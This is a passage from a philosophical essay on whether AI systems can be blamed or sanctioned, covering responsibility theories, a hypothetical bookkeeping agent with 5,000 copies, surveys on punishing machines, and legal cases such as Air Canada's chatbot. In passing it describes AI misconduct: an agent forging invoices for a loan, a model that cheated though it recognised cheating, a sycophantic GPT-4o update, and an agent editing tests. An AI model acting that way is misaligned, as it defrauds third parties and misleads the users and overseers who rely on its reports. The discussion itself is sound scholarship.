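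The exception could matter for language models, because no set of instructions can settle in advance every case that a general-purpose model will meet. But a vague instruction does not leave the design loose if the developer corrects the model whenever it interprets the instruction differently than the developer does. Each correction tightens the design, so a developer who sanctions a model often enough may remove whatever freedom made it a candidate for sanctions.

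Susan Wolf's work suggests a different reply. She held that someone incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind, so a machine that engineers built to be good might deserve praise despite its design. But she thought that someone whose past has left him unable to see or act on good reasons does not deserve blame for wrongdoing. Sanctions respond to wrongdoing, so her argument is of little use to anyone who wants to impose them. It would excuse a machine that couldn't help committing fraud, and allow blame only for one that could have seen why fraud was wrong and acted accordingly.

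### How far a machine is like a company

Founders design companies too, and most people are willing to blame a company that poisons a river. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*. The agent must face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them.

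A chemical company can meet all three. Its committees compare the cost of treating the waste with the harm of dumping it, and its managers carry out their decisions. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that such a group can be responsible over and above its members, which may help when the members' shares of the blame add up to less than the harm seems to warrant.

An AI agent that handles a firm's money seems to come close to being a moral agent, because it faces choices between honest and dishonest acts and can usually say which is which. Dai thinks AI systems fail the condition of control, because a system may represent a moral judgement well and still be unable to act on it. This is a good objection to treating a chatbot as a moral agent based on its answers to imaginary dilemmas, but a weaker one against an agent that can either send a false invoice or not. It is still uncertain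 whether the agent's judgement governs what it sends, since one of the models that Hu and colleagues trained could recognise cheating and cheated anyway.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or an agreement transfers the liability to someone else, so he does not rely on the machine's responsibility alone.

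Machines differ most from companies in the role people play. Directors can change a company's rules because they have come to care about something the founders never considered, and their views are part of how the company decides. Engineers can also change a machine, but only from outside. Some philosophers conclude that a company can escape its design and a machine cannot. Hakli and Mäkelä draw nearly the opposite lesson about companies. They think it unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members set its purposes and carry out everything it does. They note that a robot, unlike a group, at least acts without continuous human control.

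Both sides have a point, but neither gives much support for holding a machine responsible. If a company is responsible because it has people inside it, that reason doesn't apply to a machine, which has no people inside. If the responsibility moves to those people, then companies are not an example of an artificial agent that is responsible in its own right, and comparing machines to them no longer serves its purpose.

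Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, compares people, institutions and machines as possible moral agents in world politics. She complains that scholars of international relations either treat the state as a sort of large person or worry that it is a defective one because it lacks consciousness. In her view, an institution can be a moral agent without resembling a human being, so a machine's differences from humans don't count against it. She excludes present machines because they lack "reflexive autonomy". She describes a moral agent as able to reflect on its actions and their consequences, evaluate its reasons, and act on the result. She counts both ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry that had been tried out between North and South Korea as tools.

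Her verdict on the sentry still looks right. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and now revise their plans when they notice a problem. But an agent needs access to the reasons it acts on in order to evaluate them, and the evidence that models make up explanations afterwards gives some reason to think they often lack that access.

### One fraud and five thousand copies

Even if a machine's motives can be its own, we still have to identify which machine is being sanctioned. Suppose a developer rents out 5,000 copies of a bookkeeping agent to small businesses. The copies share the same parameters, but each has its own instructions from its customer and its own memory of its work. One copy, which a furniture shop has told to keep the business afloat, sends a bank forged invoices and obtains a $40,000 loan. When the bank discovers this, the developer retrains the model and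 replaces the parameters behind all 5,000 copies overnight. If the retraining is a sanction, at least four things could count as its target.

| Target | Its part in the fraud | What the retraining does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The copy at the furniture shop | Forged the invoices | Changes it, along with 4,999 others that forged nothing |
| The parameters | Gave every copy the same tendency to forge | Puts new ones in their place |
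| The trained character | Showed itself in the forgery | Alters it, or ends it |
| The product | Carried the brand name | Leaves it on sale in a new version |

Punishing only the copy, the obvious culprit, would achieve very little. Suppose the developer runs the furniture shop's situation 1,000 times with the old parameters, and the agent forges invoices in 20 of the runs. If about 50 copies face similar situations each month, the developer should expect roughly one fraud a month (50 × 0.02). Suspending one copy out of 5,000 barely changes that rate, so the developer has to change the parameters to prevent the next fraud.

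The reruns also show how little separates the guilty copy from the honest ones. All 1,000 runs began with the same character, instructions and temptation, and differed only in the chance involved in choosing each word. Chance plays a part in human crime too, but nobody can rerun a theft to measure how large a part, and we usually assume that something about the thief explains it. Here the developer knows that the same agent would have stayed honest 98% of the time. That does not excuse the forgery, since a bookkeeper who gives in to one temptation in fifty is still a forger. But it makes it hard to argue that the guilty copy is worse than the others and so deserves different treatment.

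Those who want to punish the guilty therefore have reason to sanction the copy, while preventing fraud is a reason to change the parameters. Finding the copy guilty and then correcting the parameters, as a defender of sanctions might propose, is like convicting one agent and sentencing another, unless all 5,000 copies are a single agent. They don't behave like one, since they share no memories and may work for competing firms. If the bank also used a copy to check loan applications, and that copy caught the forgery, it would receive the same correction as the forger.

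Sparrow's test for punishment can be applied to both responses. Suppose the developer later finds that it misread the records and that a copy at a different shop sent the invoices. It would have a mistake to put right if it had suspended the first copy, but nothing to undo if it had only retrained the model, because both copies ran on the same parameters. Retraining therefore doesn't depend on which copy acted, and if it sanctions anything, it sanctions the tendency that all the copies share.

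That tendency belongs to the trained character, which is the natural target for attributability. We might think badly of a dishonest character whichever copy revealed it, just as we might think badly of a man who we learned would forge invoices if he were short of money. But we don't fine him for that, because accountability normally requires an act, and only one of the 5,000 copies has acted. So attributability and accountability may have different targets, which seldom happens with people.

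The product is easier to sanction than any of the others, because customers can stop buying it and a regulator can ban it. It also outlasts its versions. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it restored an older model under the same name. But a brand name has no motives, and the developer bears the loss.

### Whether the offender survives its correction

A sanction also has to reach the agent that offended, and many copies exist only for the length of a task. If the furniture shop's copy had shut down after obtaining the loan, only a record of it would be left by the time the bank complained. The developer could start a fresh copy from the same parameters and give it that record to read, but this would not bring the culprit back. Mele believes that a minuteling and the person whose psychology it received are two people, not one person in two places. If even copied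 memories don't make the minuteling the one who did what it seems to remember, reading a record would not make the new copy the forger.

Retraining raises the same problem for parameters. If the developer keeps a backup, as Anthropic has promised to do for its released models, the file that produced the forgery stays unchanged in storage while an altered version does the bookkeeping. One could describe this as correcting the offender, or as storing the offender and replacing it with a similar model that doesn't forge. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a person reforms, because no unreformed copy of the person remains.

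One possible solution is to identify AI agents the way we identify companies. A company whose directors have all left can still apologise for what it did under them and repay what it took, because it keeps its name, records and debts. People could similarly treat an AI agent as whatever continues a particular account, memory and history, regardless of its parameters. The copy at the furniture shop would then be the same agent after the retraining. It could read in its records that it had forged the invoices, tell the bank which ones were false and work under closer checks until people trusted it again. This rule would also make deterrence more feasible, because an agent with a lasting memory and a continuing job is more likely than a short-lived copy to learn of a penalty and to have goals that the penalty could set back.

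Such a rule would be enough for the substitute practice, which needs only an agent that the response can reach and improve. It is less clear that the rule could make the agent deserve anything. Suppose Beth had stolen from her department before the brainwashers changed her. She remembers the theft and still has the money, so she ought to give it back. But her colleagues might find it hard to resent her if the brainwashers had also removed whatever in her made her steal.

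## Whether people want machines blamed and punished

We can only guess that Beth's colleagues would find it hard to resent her, but psychologists can test guesses about how people react. Their results matter most to the process view, which starts from what people do when they hold others responsible. If people readily blamed machines and wanted them punished, a process theorist would have some evidence that our practice already extends to machines.

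In 2016 John Danaher predicted that people would want someone punished for the harm machines do but would find nobody suitable. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. As Kneer and Christen present his argument, people are retributivists, so when an agent causes harm they want to hold somebody responsible and punish them, but a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Unlike the responsibility gap, the retribution gap depends on human psychology. If people reacted to harm from machines as they do to damage from hail, there might still be nobody to blame, but they would not want anyone punished.

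Danaher thinks the gap could lead people to blame the wrong party, weaken their trust in the law, or give opponents of retributivism an opportunity. Cogley replies that the last might be good. The psychological premise is less secure than Danaher suggests. Kneer and Christen call the evidence mixed, and cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, whose data favour the view that people punish for its social benefits.

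### How much responsibility people assign

Kneer and Christen tested the prediction on Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, analysing answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Each read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot had bombed the soldiers instead. The pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

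People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held Woods more responsible than EMEX2, but EMEX2's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In Japan it did not differ clearly from the midpoint. Most of these readers apparently did not baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had written that we typically do. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 instead of Woods, so the average responsibility rating for pilot and general together was nearly the same in both versions.

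Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems correct. But they asked only how wrong the act was and how far each party was causally and morally responsible, not whether anyone should be punished. A reader could call EMEX2 responsible and still think it pointless to punish a machine.

"Responsible" may also have meant different things to different readers. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) separated eight senses of the word in two studies, with 200 and 194 participants in the United States. Each participant read eight short cases about real defendants in Florida. In half the cases a human judge had assessed whether the defendant should get bail, and in the other half an AI program had. The assessment was advice to a judge in the first study and the decision itself in the second. Participants then rated how much they agreed with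 statements about the human or the program.

| Sense | What the statement said about the human or program | Rating of AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Should make sure that the defendant's rights are protected | Lower |
| Task | Has the job of protecting those rights | Lower |
| Authority | Is in charge of preventing further offences | Lower |
| Power | Has the skills needed | Lower |
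| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | Slightly lower as adviser, similar as decision-maker |
| Cause | Brought about the outcome | Similar |
| Blame or praise | Deserves blame or praise for the outcome | Blame similar, praise lower for AI as decision-maker |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | Similar |

The equal blame is less striking because blame and liability got the lowest ratings of the eight senses, for both humans and the program, which left little room to blame one less than the other. People also gave the program less praise, which is hard to explain if the blame ratings reflect a considered judgement about what the program is. If people thought it enough of an agent to deserve as much blame as a judge, we would expect them to praise it as much too. Lima and colleagues suggest that people have an impulse to blame that does not extend to praise.

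Answerability got the highest rating for both. It is unclear whether this supports Tigard's idea of technological answerability, because "the program should justify its decision" is ambiguous. Someone could agree with it because they think a defendant is entitled to an explanation, and expect the company that built the program to make one possible.

### Whether people want the machine punished

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 people in the United States directly about punishment. They gave each participant a case of harm from medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either under human supervision or completely autonomous. Participants rated the agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

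| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

It made little difference whether the machine had a body. Both machines and humans got higher ratings for responsibility and punishment when they acted without supervision.

An average of 1.42 might suggest that most people wanted a mild punishment for the machine, but the spread of the answers suggests otherwise. Their standard deviation was 1.28, which is large on such a short scale. An answer of 0 or 3 lies 1.5 from the midpoint, a squared distance of 2.25, while an answer of 1 or 2 has a squared distance of only 0.25. The average squared distance equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared gap between the mean and the midpoint, which is 1.28² + 0.08², or about 1.64. If e is the share of answers at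 the two ends of the scale, then

2.25e + 0.25(1 − e) = 1.64,

so e is about 0.7. Roughly 70% of participants therefore chose one extreme or the other. For the mean to come out at 1.42, at least 30% must have wanted no punishment and at least a quarter must have wanted the maximum. The "intermediate" result is largely a disagreement between people who thought punishing a machine made no sense and people who wanted it punished severely.

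Before reading the case, participants assigned to judge a machine doubted, on average, that punishing one would deter it from further offences or satisfy retribution, though they thought it could help the machine learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for legal punishment. The researchers call this a contradiction, because people wanted to punish machines while believing that punishment would mostly fail and opposing the conditions that would make it possible.

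The contradiction is weaker than that. A machine needs assets to pay a fine, but an army can scrap a robot that owns nothing and has never gone anywhere by itself. The question about deterrence concerned the machine's own future conduct, but someone might want the machine punished to show other people that the act was wrong, a possibility Lima and colleagues mention. People also often want a punishment that will do no good, as when they wish that a dictator who died peacefully had stood trial.

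People who expected punishment to deter the machine or satisfy retribution tended to want more of it (r = 0.34 and 0.28), but there was almost no correlation between expecting it to reform the machine and wanting more of it (r = −0.02). Lima and colleagues suggest that people may chiefly want reform from punishing machines, but this last figure counts against that. It is also troubling for defenders of machine sanctions, because a company that responded to a harmful act by retraining its model, which mainly serves reform, might leave the people who most wanted punishment unsatisfied.

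*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) seems, from its title, to have found that people separate punishment from blame. In two online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched videos of a small humanoid robot. The robot said it had seen a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall, and could have diverted it onto a track where it would have killed one person. It did nothing, and the four died. The robot told some participants this without emotion, but told others that it felt guilty and ashamed, while it lowered its head and its eyes glowed blue.

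On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans gave the robot an average of 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment for the deaths. The Dutch averages were 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups therefore blamed the robot a little more than they wanted it punished. The title is based on a different result, from Lee and colleagues' test of whether people's ratings of the robot's ability to think and to feel predicted how much they blamed or punished it. In both studies these ratings helped to predict punishment but not, in the main analysis, blame. This doesn't show that people punish robots they do not blame. In the study by Lima and colleagues, too, the averages for responsibility and punishment were almost the same.

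Lee and colleagues also suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. Their American data fit this poorly, because participants who thought the robot could feel more tended to want more punishment. This pattern appeared after the analysis controlled for what participants would have done in the robot's place.

### Reading about a robot and arguing with one

People who read about EMEX2 have lost nothing themselves and can't argue with it. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) instead gave 40 students a grievance against Robovie, a humanoid robot in the room with them. After some friendly conversation, Robovie judged a game in which the student could win $20 by finding seven items. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie insisted that each student had found only five items and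 refused to award the prize. Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human and more accountable than they would a vending machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that half of them thought Robovie was conscious but only about 30% thought it had emotions, so at least a third of the students must have held it accountable without believing that it had emotions. Himma and Véliz would say that these students were mistaken, but the finding suggests that people sometimes assign blame without evidence of feeling.

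Lee and colleagues also ran their experiment in a laboratory, where 106 people each sat alone with the robot. These participants' ratings of the robot's mind predicted neither blame nor punishment. The researchers conclude that people are readier to punish robots online, perhaps because meeting an experimenter makes people more careful about social norms. But the groups also differed in their moral views. In the laboratory, 67% would have diverted the train, compared with only 35% of the Americans and 25% of the Dutch people online. Most of the online participants therefore had little reason to condemn the robot for failing to divert it.

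In one of the two live experiments, Robovie cheated the students themselves, while in the other the miners existed only in a story. This difference may matter more than the presence of a robot. Another experiment, by Ferdig and Mishra, also involved a personal loss. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes how people who discovered that a computer had divided a shared fund unfairly gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They later recognised that money meant nothing to it. A survey might have missed this reaction, because people who have time to think can ask themselves what taking money from a computer would accomplish.

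A weakness of both live experiments is that people hidden from the participant controlled the robot. Cogley reports that 71% of Kahn's students thought Robovie was acting entirely by itself, so some of the others may have been blaming whoever they suspected of controlling it.

### Questions that invite blame

Researchers can also produce some of the blame they measure. Lee and colleagues asked how much punishment a robot deserves, which suggests that it could deserve some. A participant can still answer "none", but only by rejecting that suggestion. Lima and colleagues told some participants that the machine was "completely autonomous", and Kneer and Christen told theirs that EMEX2 made its own decisions. Such descriptions are needed to test Sparrow's case, but they stipulate much of what philosophers dispute about real machines. The answers therefore concern a machine that decides for itself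 and may not apply to one that only seems to.

Kahn's interviews had a different problem, which is that the questions may have influenced the ratings. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists 81 questions before the scales for responsibility and accountability, 27 each about Robovie, a vending machine and a human. The students had to say whether Robovie could be embarrassed or be their friend, whether they could forgive it, and whether it should be allowed to vote. If the interviewers kept to that order, the students had spent a long time thinking about Robovie as a possible person before they rated its accountability. Comparing Robovie with a human and a vending machine also makes a rating between the two look like the natural answer.

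The wording of a survey question can determine what counts as punishment. Ungless and colleagues discuss a study by Waytz and others of accidents involving self-driving cars, which measured blame partly by asking what response was deserved. The question asked whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". Someone who only wanted to prevent another crash could agree that the car should be destroyed without blaming it, but their answer would still count as blame.

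A better questionnaire could separate these motives by asking whether the car should be destroyed even if engineers had already fixed the fault. People who only wanted safety would have no reason to say yes, but those who wanted retribution still might.

### Whether the pattern holds for language models

None of these experiments used a language model. In March 2025 Ungless and colleagues reviewed research on the public's wish to punish AI and called it scant, but they ran no experiment of their own. It is therefore uncertain whether people would also place a chatbot or an AI agent somewhere between a person and a vending machine, or disagree as sharply about punishing it.

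Language models may provoke stronger reactions. In the first online study by Lee and colleagues, a few words of remorse, a lowered head and blue eyes raised the robot's average rating for the ability to think from 3.95 to 5.08, and for the ability to feel from 2.72 to 4.06. Language models can express remorse at much greater length and fit it to the complaint. The effect on blame is harder to predict. People may hold a machine more responsible if it seems to understand what it did, but Ungless and colleagues note that an effective attempt at repair can reduce the desire for punishment. Familiarity could weaken both effects, since a user who has received the same apology five times may stop treating it as an apology.

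People already sanction chatbots informally. Ungless and colleagues point to the many frustrating conversations with ChatGPT that users post online for others to ridicule. They suggest that developers could give people a structured way to express disapproval and use this feedback to improve the model, but they leave open whether people would accept this as an outlet for their wish to punish. Clicking a thumbs-down button may well help train a future version, but it might not satisfy the person who clicks it.

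For serious harms, they warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what the public wants. Punishing a developer instead of the machine may not close the gap because, as the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues, victims cannot simply choose to take satisfaction from a substitute. Deleting the machine may not close it either, since people do not seem to regard being switched off as harmful in itself. Ungless and colleagues think that destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program. The victims of the bookkeeping agent's fraud might be even less satisfied if they learned that 4,999 other copies were still running.

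Cogley is more optimistic about Danaher's gap. He thinks engineers could build robots that people would find satisfying to punish, and he has some support from Kahn's students, who readily held Robovie accountable. But holding a robot accountable in an interview is very different from being satisfied by its punishment, which none of these experiments tested. Even if punishing a robot satisfied people, a retributivist would object that their satisfaction doesn't make the robot deserve it.

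### What popular blame can prove

Kneer and Christen think it is theoretically uncontroversial that blaming autonomous systems makes no sense, so they regard the blame they found as misplaced. A process theorist could treat the same answers as evidence that people are beginning to include machines in the practice of holding responsible. We cannot tell from the answers which reading is right, because each is based on a different view of what makes something responsible.

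Kneer and Christen offer two possible explanations for these reactions. People may mistakenly credit machines with malice or recklessness, or they may talk as if machines had intentions because this is a convenient way to predict what machines will do, without believing it. Evidence on what people believe is mixed. Ungless and colleagues report that in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants who agreed that a robot "knew" harm would occur meant it literally. But participants in the study by Lima and colleagues thought machines were barely aware of what they were doing, and many still wanted them punished.

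Even a process theorist has reason to discount blame that rests on a factual mistake, for the same reason that blaming Champagne's traveller does not make her a spy. Blame would be better evidence of a practice if people went on blaming a machine after learning how it works. It would also have to be reasonably widespread, and people are sharply divided over punishment, which suggests that there is not yet a typical response for the process view to start from.

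An experimenter could test this by explaining to participants how the machine reached its decision and then asking them again. Their answers would probably depend on the explanation. For example, students who learned that a person had been controlling Robovie would presumably want their $20 from that person.

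## The makers and users: what sanctioning a machine does to human responsibility

Whoever was secretly controlling Robovie could avoid blame by letting the students keep blaming the robot. Companies can have the same incentive to let a machine take the blame. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he took Air Canada to a tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay him.

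The argument failed, but it explains why people with no interest in the metaphysics of blame may still oppose blaming machines. If a machine can be blamed, the people who built, sold or used it may escape blame themselves.

People can also blame whoever was nearest the machine. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving test car hit in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show behind the wheel, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Uber, which was testing the car and had switched off its built-in emergency braking, faced no criminal charge.

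The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she could have looked up and braked. But her case complicates the usual remedy of insisting that some human is always responsible, because an organisation can meet that demand by blaming its least powerful employee.

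### A debtor with no money

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. This was legally possible, because legislatures can give legal personality to almost anything and can choose which rights and duties come with it. Critics replied that a duty is worthless if nobody can enforce it, and cited the International Tin Council, which a group of states had used to control the tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court found no rule that made members pay the debts of a body with its own legal personality.

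A robot could shield its makers from liability, as the Council shielded its members. Suppose that the bookkeeping agent's 5,000 copies commit about twelve frauds a year, each costing a bank $40,000, and that the developer could prevent them with checks costing $100,000 a year. If the developer must pay for the damage, it will owe $480,000 a year without the checks, so it will buy them. Now suppose that each copy is an electronic person with $5,000 in its account, and that the banks can claim only against the copy. The frauds then cost the developer at most $60,000 a year, so it saves money by letting them happen.

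Courts can hold a legal person's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If the legal person is a robot that nobody has directed since its launch, they might find no one to hold liable. The critics allowed that very careful planning might solve these problems, but they saw no moral need to take the risk. In 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

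All this counts against letting a machine's liability replace its maker's, but not against making the machine liable too, because the bank could then still collect from the developer. The moral version of the objection is harder to fix by careful legal drafting. People who have watched an army scrap a drone may lose interest in whoever launched it. Kneer and Christen's results hint that people divide up a fairly fixed amount of responsibility, so if they came to hold a machine as responsible as a human pilot, they might hold the general less responsible.

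### Whether accountability works only on people

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has long opposed treating AI as a moral agent, has developed the objection for government offices. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn of "ethics sinks", responsibility gaps that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. If a benefits office refuses a claim and says the AI decided, and everyone accepts that as an answer, the office has an ethics sink.

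Officials normally give up some of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return carry little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is democratic only if responsibility passes up a chain that ends with elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a machine would break the chain. They assume, as many philosophers do, that we hold people accountable to maintain or improve society. Accountability then requires agents who understand their duties and have a lasting aversion to penalties. People dislike losing money, status and years of their lives, and nobody can switch that off. An engineer can easily design an AI system to respond to incentives, but the engineer, the operator or a hacker can just as easily stop it from responding. Schmitz and Bryson therefore liken the sanctions proposed by Floridi and Sanders to swatting flies, and conclude that only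 humans should count as accountable.

This is a strong argument against deterring machines. For a machine, the size of the sanction (S in the condition p × S > b) is a setting that somebody else controls. A developer that found its agent too cautious could set S to zero.

The argument may not exclude every machine forever. Courts fine companies even though a company's aversions are not permanent either. A new board can change the company's priorities or wind it up overnight. Schmitz and Bryson themselves accept that legal entities, as well as humans, can be responsible. They could reply that a company has people in it who dislike losing money, but a machine's owners could fill the same role.

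Their practical advice deals with crumple zones better than simply requiring a responsible human does. They would introduce AI only where staff can verify that it is working correctly, though staff need not understand its internals to do so. For example, if a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and check whether it found them. A clerk who lacks the means or time to check should not be blamed for the system's errors.

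### Supervisors and their machines

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that philosophers find responsibility gaps because they imagine robots acting alone. He grants that a self-driving car is an agent of a kind, because it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows rules. But people choose its destination and can stop it or change its software. Nyholm calls this supervised and deferential agency, and says the car and the humans are collaborating.

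Nyholm compares the car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if it went wrong, so we hold the adult responsible. To decide who is responsible for what a machine does, he would ask who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works.

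For the bookkeeping agent, these questions don't all have the same answer. The furniture shop set the goal and could have read the invoices. The developer shaped the agent's tendencies and is the only one who can retrain it. Either could have stopped it. Nyholm says he can't settle how to divide responsibility in such cases. He also limits his claim to machines that people can control, and accepts that a robot that escaped their control could leave a real gap in responsibility.

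Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that machines have supervised agency but denies that this amounts to people and machines working together. On his view, people use such machines as instruments, much as they may use animals, and are responsible for the results as users. This seems the more natural description of a drone or a car, just as we would say that a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is using the dog rather than working with it.

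Neither view rules out attenuated responsibility. The child with the gun is a good example of it, since we blame the adult for the robbery, but an eight-year-old would bear a little of the responsibility too. Nyholm argues that cars are not responsible, because they cannot discuss reasons for and against what they do or defend their position when criticised. Language models can do both, at least in words, so his reason for excluding cars doesn't apply to them without further argument.

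### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person who wants to activate an autonomous robot must first voluntarily and publicly accept responsibility for whatever it does, including things nobody could have foreseen. They made this "blank check" proposal for military robots in 2015, with a senior officer or politician in mind, and now extend it to all robots.

They ask the reader to imagine that a robot kills many people and a mob blames you, though you had nothing to do with it. They then suppose instead that you switched the robot on, having promised to answer for it so that the public would let you. The blame now seems far more justified, in their view because you accepted responsibility beforehand. Someone who steps forward only after the killings is a martyr, and someone the community picks out afterwards is a scapegoat. The promise is also a deterrent,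 because a person who will be punished for a robot's crimes has reason to leave it switched off.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that a declaration can't make a faultless person blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the robot would have done nothing if nobody had vouched for it, and that this indirect fault is enough when there is no other. Their answer works better for debts than for blame. A father who guarantees his daughter's loan must pay if she defaults, but he hasn't defaulted, and nobody thinks worse of him. Similarly, the officer may owe the victims compensation and a resignation without deserving to be treated as a murderer. In practice, firms might also pay someone poor or desperate to sign, and that person would then take the blame for a machine they had little control over.

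Champagne and Tonkens reject sanctions on machines as "pretense", and cite Tigard among those who defend them. But their own proposal, in which an officer vouches for a robot, doesn't require them to reject sanctions. A daughter still owes the money on a loan her father has guaranteed, and a robot could likewise have some small responsibility even though an officer had vouched for it. They exclude the robot because they separately believe that blame and punishment are meaningless for something that feels no pain.

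### Too many people to blame

By 2024 Kiener had come to think that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people rather than none. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver would behave badly if he called it bad luck and drove home. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an account, an assurance that he took care, and some acknowledgement of his part in the death. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who

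1. caused or contributed to a harm, and
2. had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

People may have to answer for a harm even if they were not at fault. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must both answer to the victims because both had a duty to guard against accidents. Testers, regulators and designers may have to as well.

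Kiener borrows from Michael Zimmerman the point that a person can be *fully* responsible without being *solely* responsible. Involving more people does not make each one less responsible. If two assassins shoot the same man, neither can use the other as an excuse. In practice, however, holding everyone answerable would take too long, and singling out a few would be arbitrary.

This probably does not remove the gap Matthias described, which concerned blame. Kiener replies that once everyone involved has explained, apologised and given assurances, it is unclear why we should also need blame, unless the explanations reveal a fault. The families of the soldiers in Libya might disagree. Kiener's strategy resembles Tigard's in that both fill the gap with a weaker form of responsibility, which Tigard assigns to machines and Kiener to people.

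His account is the best answer to the moral form of the shield objection. If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, blaming a machine takes none away from its developer, though people do mistakenly think it does. A machine would also make Kiener's practical problem worse, because an organisation that must choose whom to single out will be tempted to choose the machine, the only candidate that cannot sue or speak to journalists.

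### Control before blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) propose in *Artificial agents* that we stop talking about responsibility gaps. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do what is impossible.

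The argument overlooks a version of the gap that involves no contradiction. People who believe in the gap can say that victims reasonably expect someone to answer for a wrongful death, and that in these cases the expectation is not met. That would be disappointing, but they don't have to say that blame is fitting and has no target.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing about why responsibility gaps seem so common. Sparrow thinks something is missing if nobody faces the war crimes charge that a human pilot would face. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if the aircraft isn't a moral agent, we should compare it with a small child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks something. They add that blame often belongs to someone earlier in the chain of events. People who set up a machine to escape blame are indirectly to blame, morally, for what it does, even if the arrangement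 protects them in court.

They propose to look instead for *control gaps*. An agent has a control gap if the control it actually has falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or ought to imitate. A drunk driver has one, and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk before he hits anybody. A sober driver whom the sun dazzles may cause just as bad a crash without having one. For machines, the duty to close such gaps falls on the "enablers", who include designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can do it in four ways:

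- make the machine a genuine moral agent
- give human operators meaningful control over it
- re-engineer it or surround it with safety barriers
- restrict where and how people may use it.

Of the proposals that start from human responsibility, this one is the most compatible with sanctioning machines, because the company that owns the bug-fixing agent would take much the same steps under either approach. On this view, correcting a machine also exposes its owner to more blame. Once the company has restricted or retrained the agent for editing tests, it cannot plead ignorance if the agent edits them again.

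The first method on the list allows for a machine that is responsible in the ordinary way. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat any machine short of that as imitating moral control, which does not make the machine itself responsible.

### Prosecuting a machine

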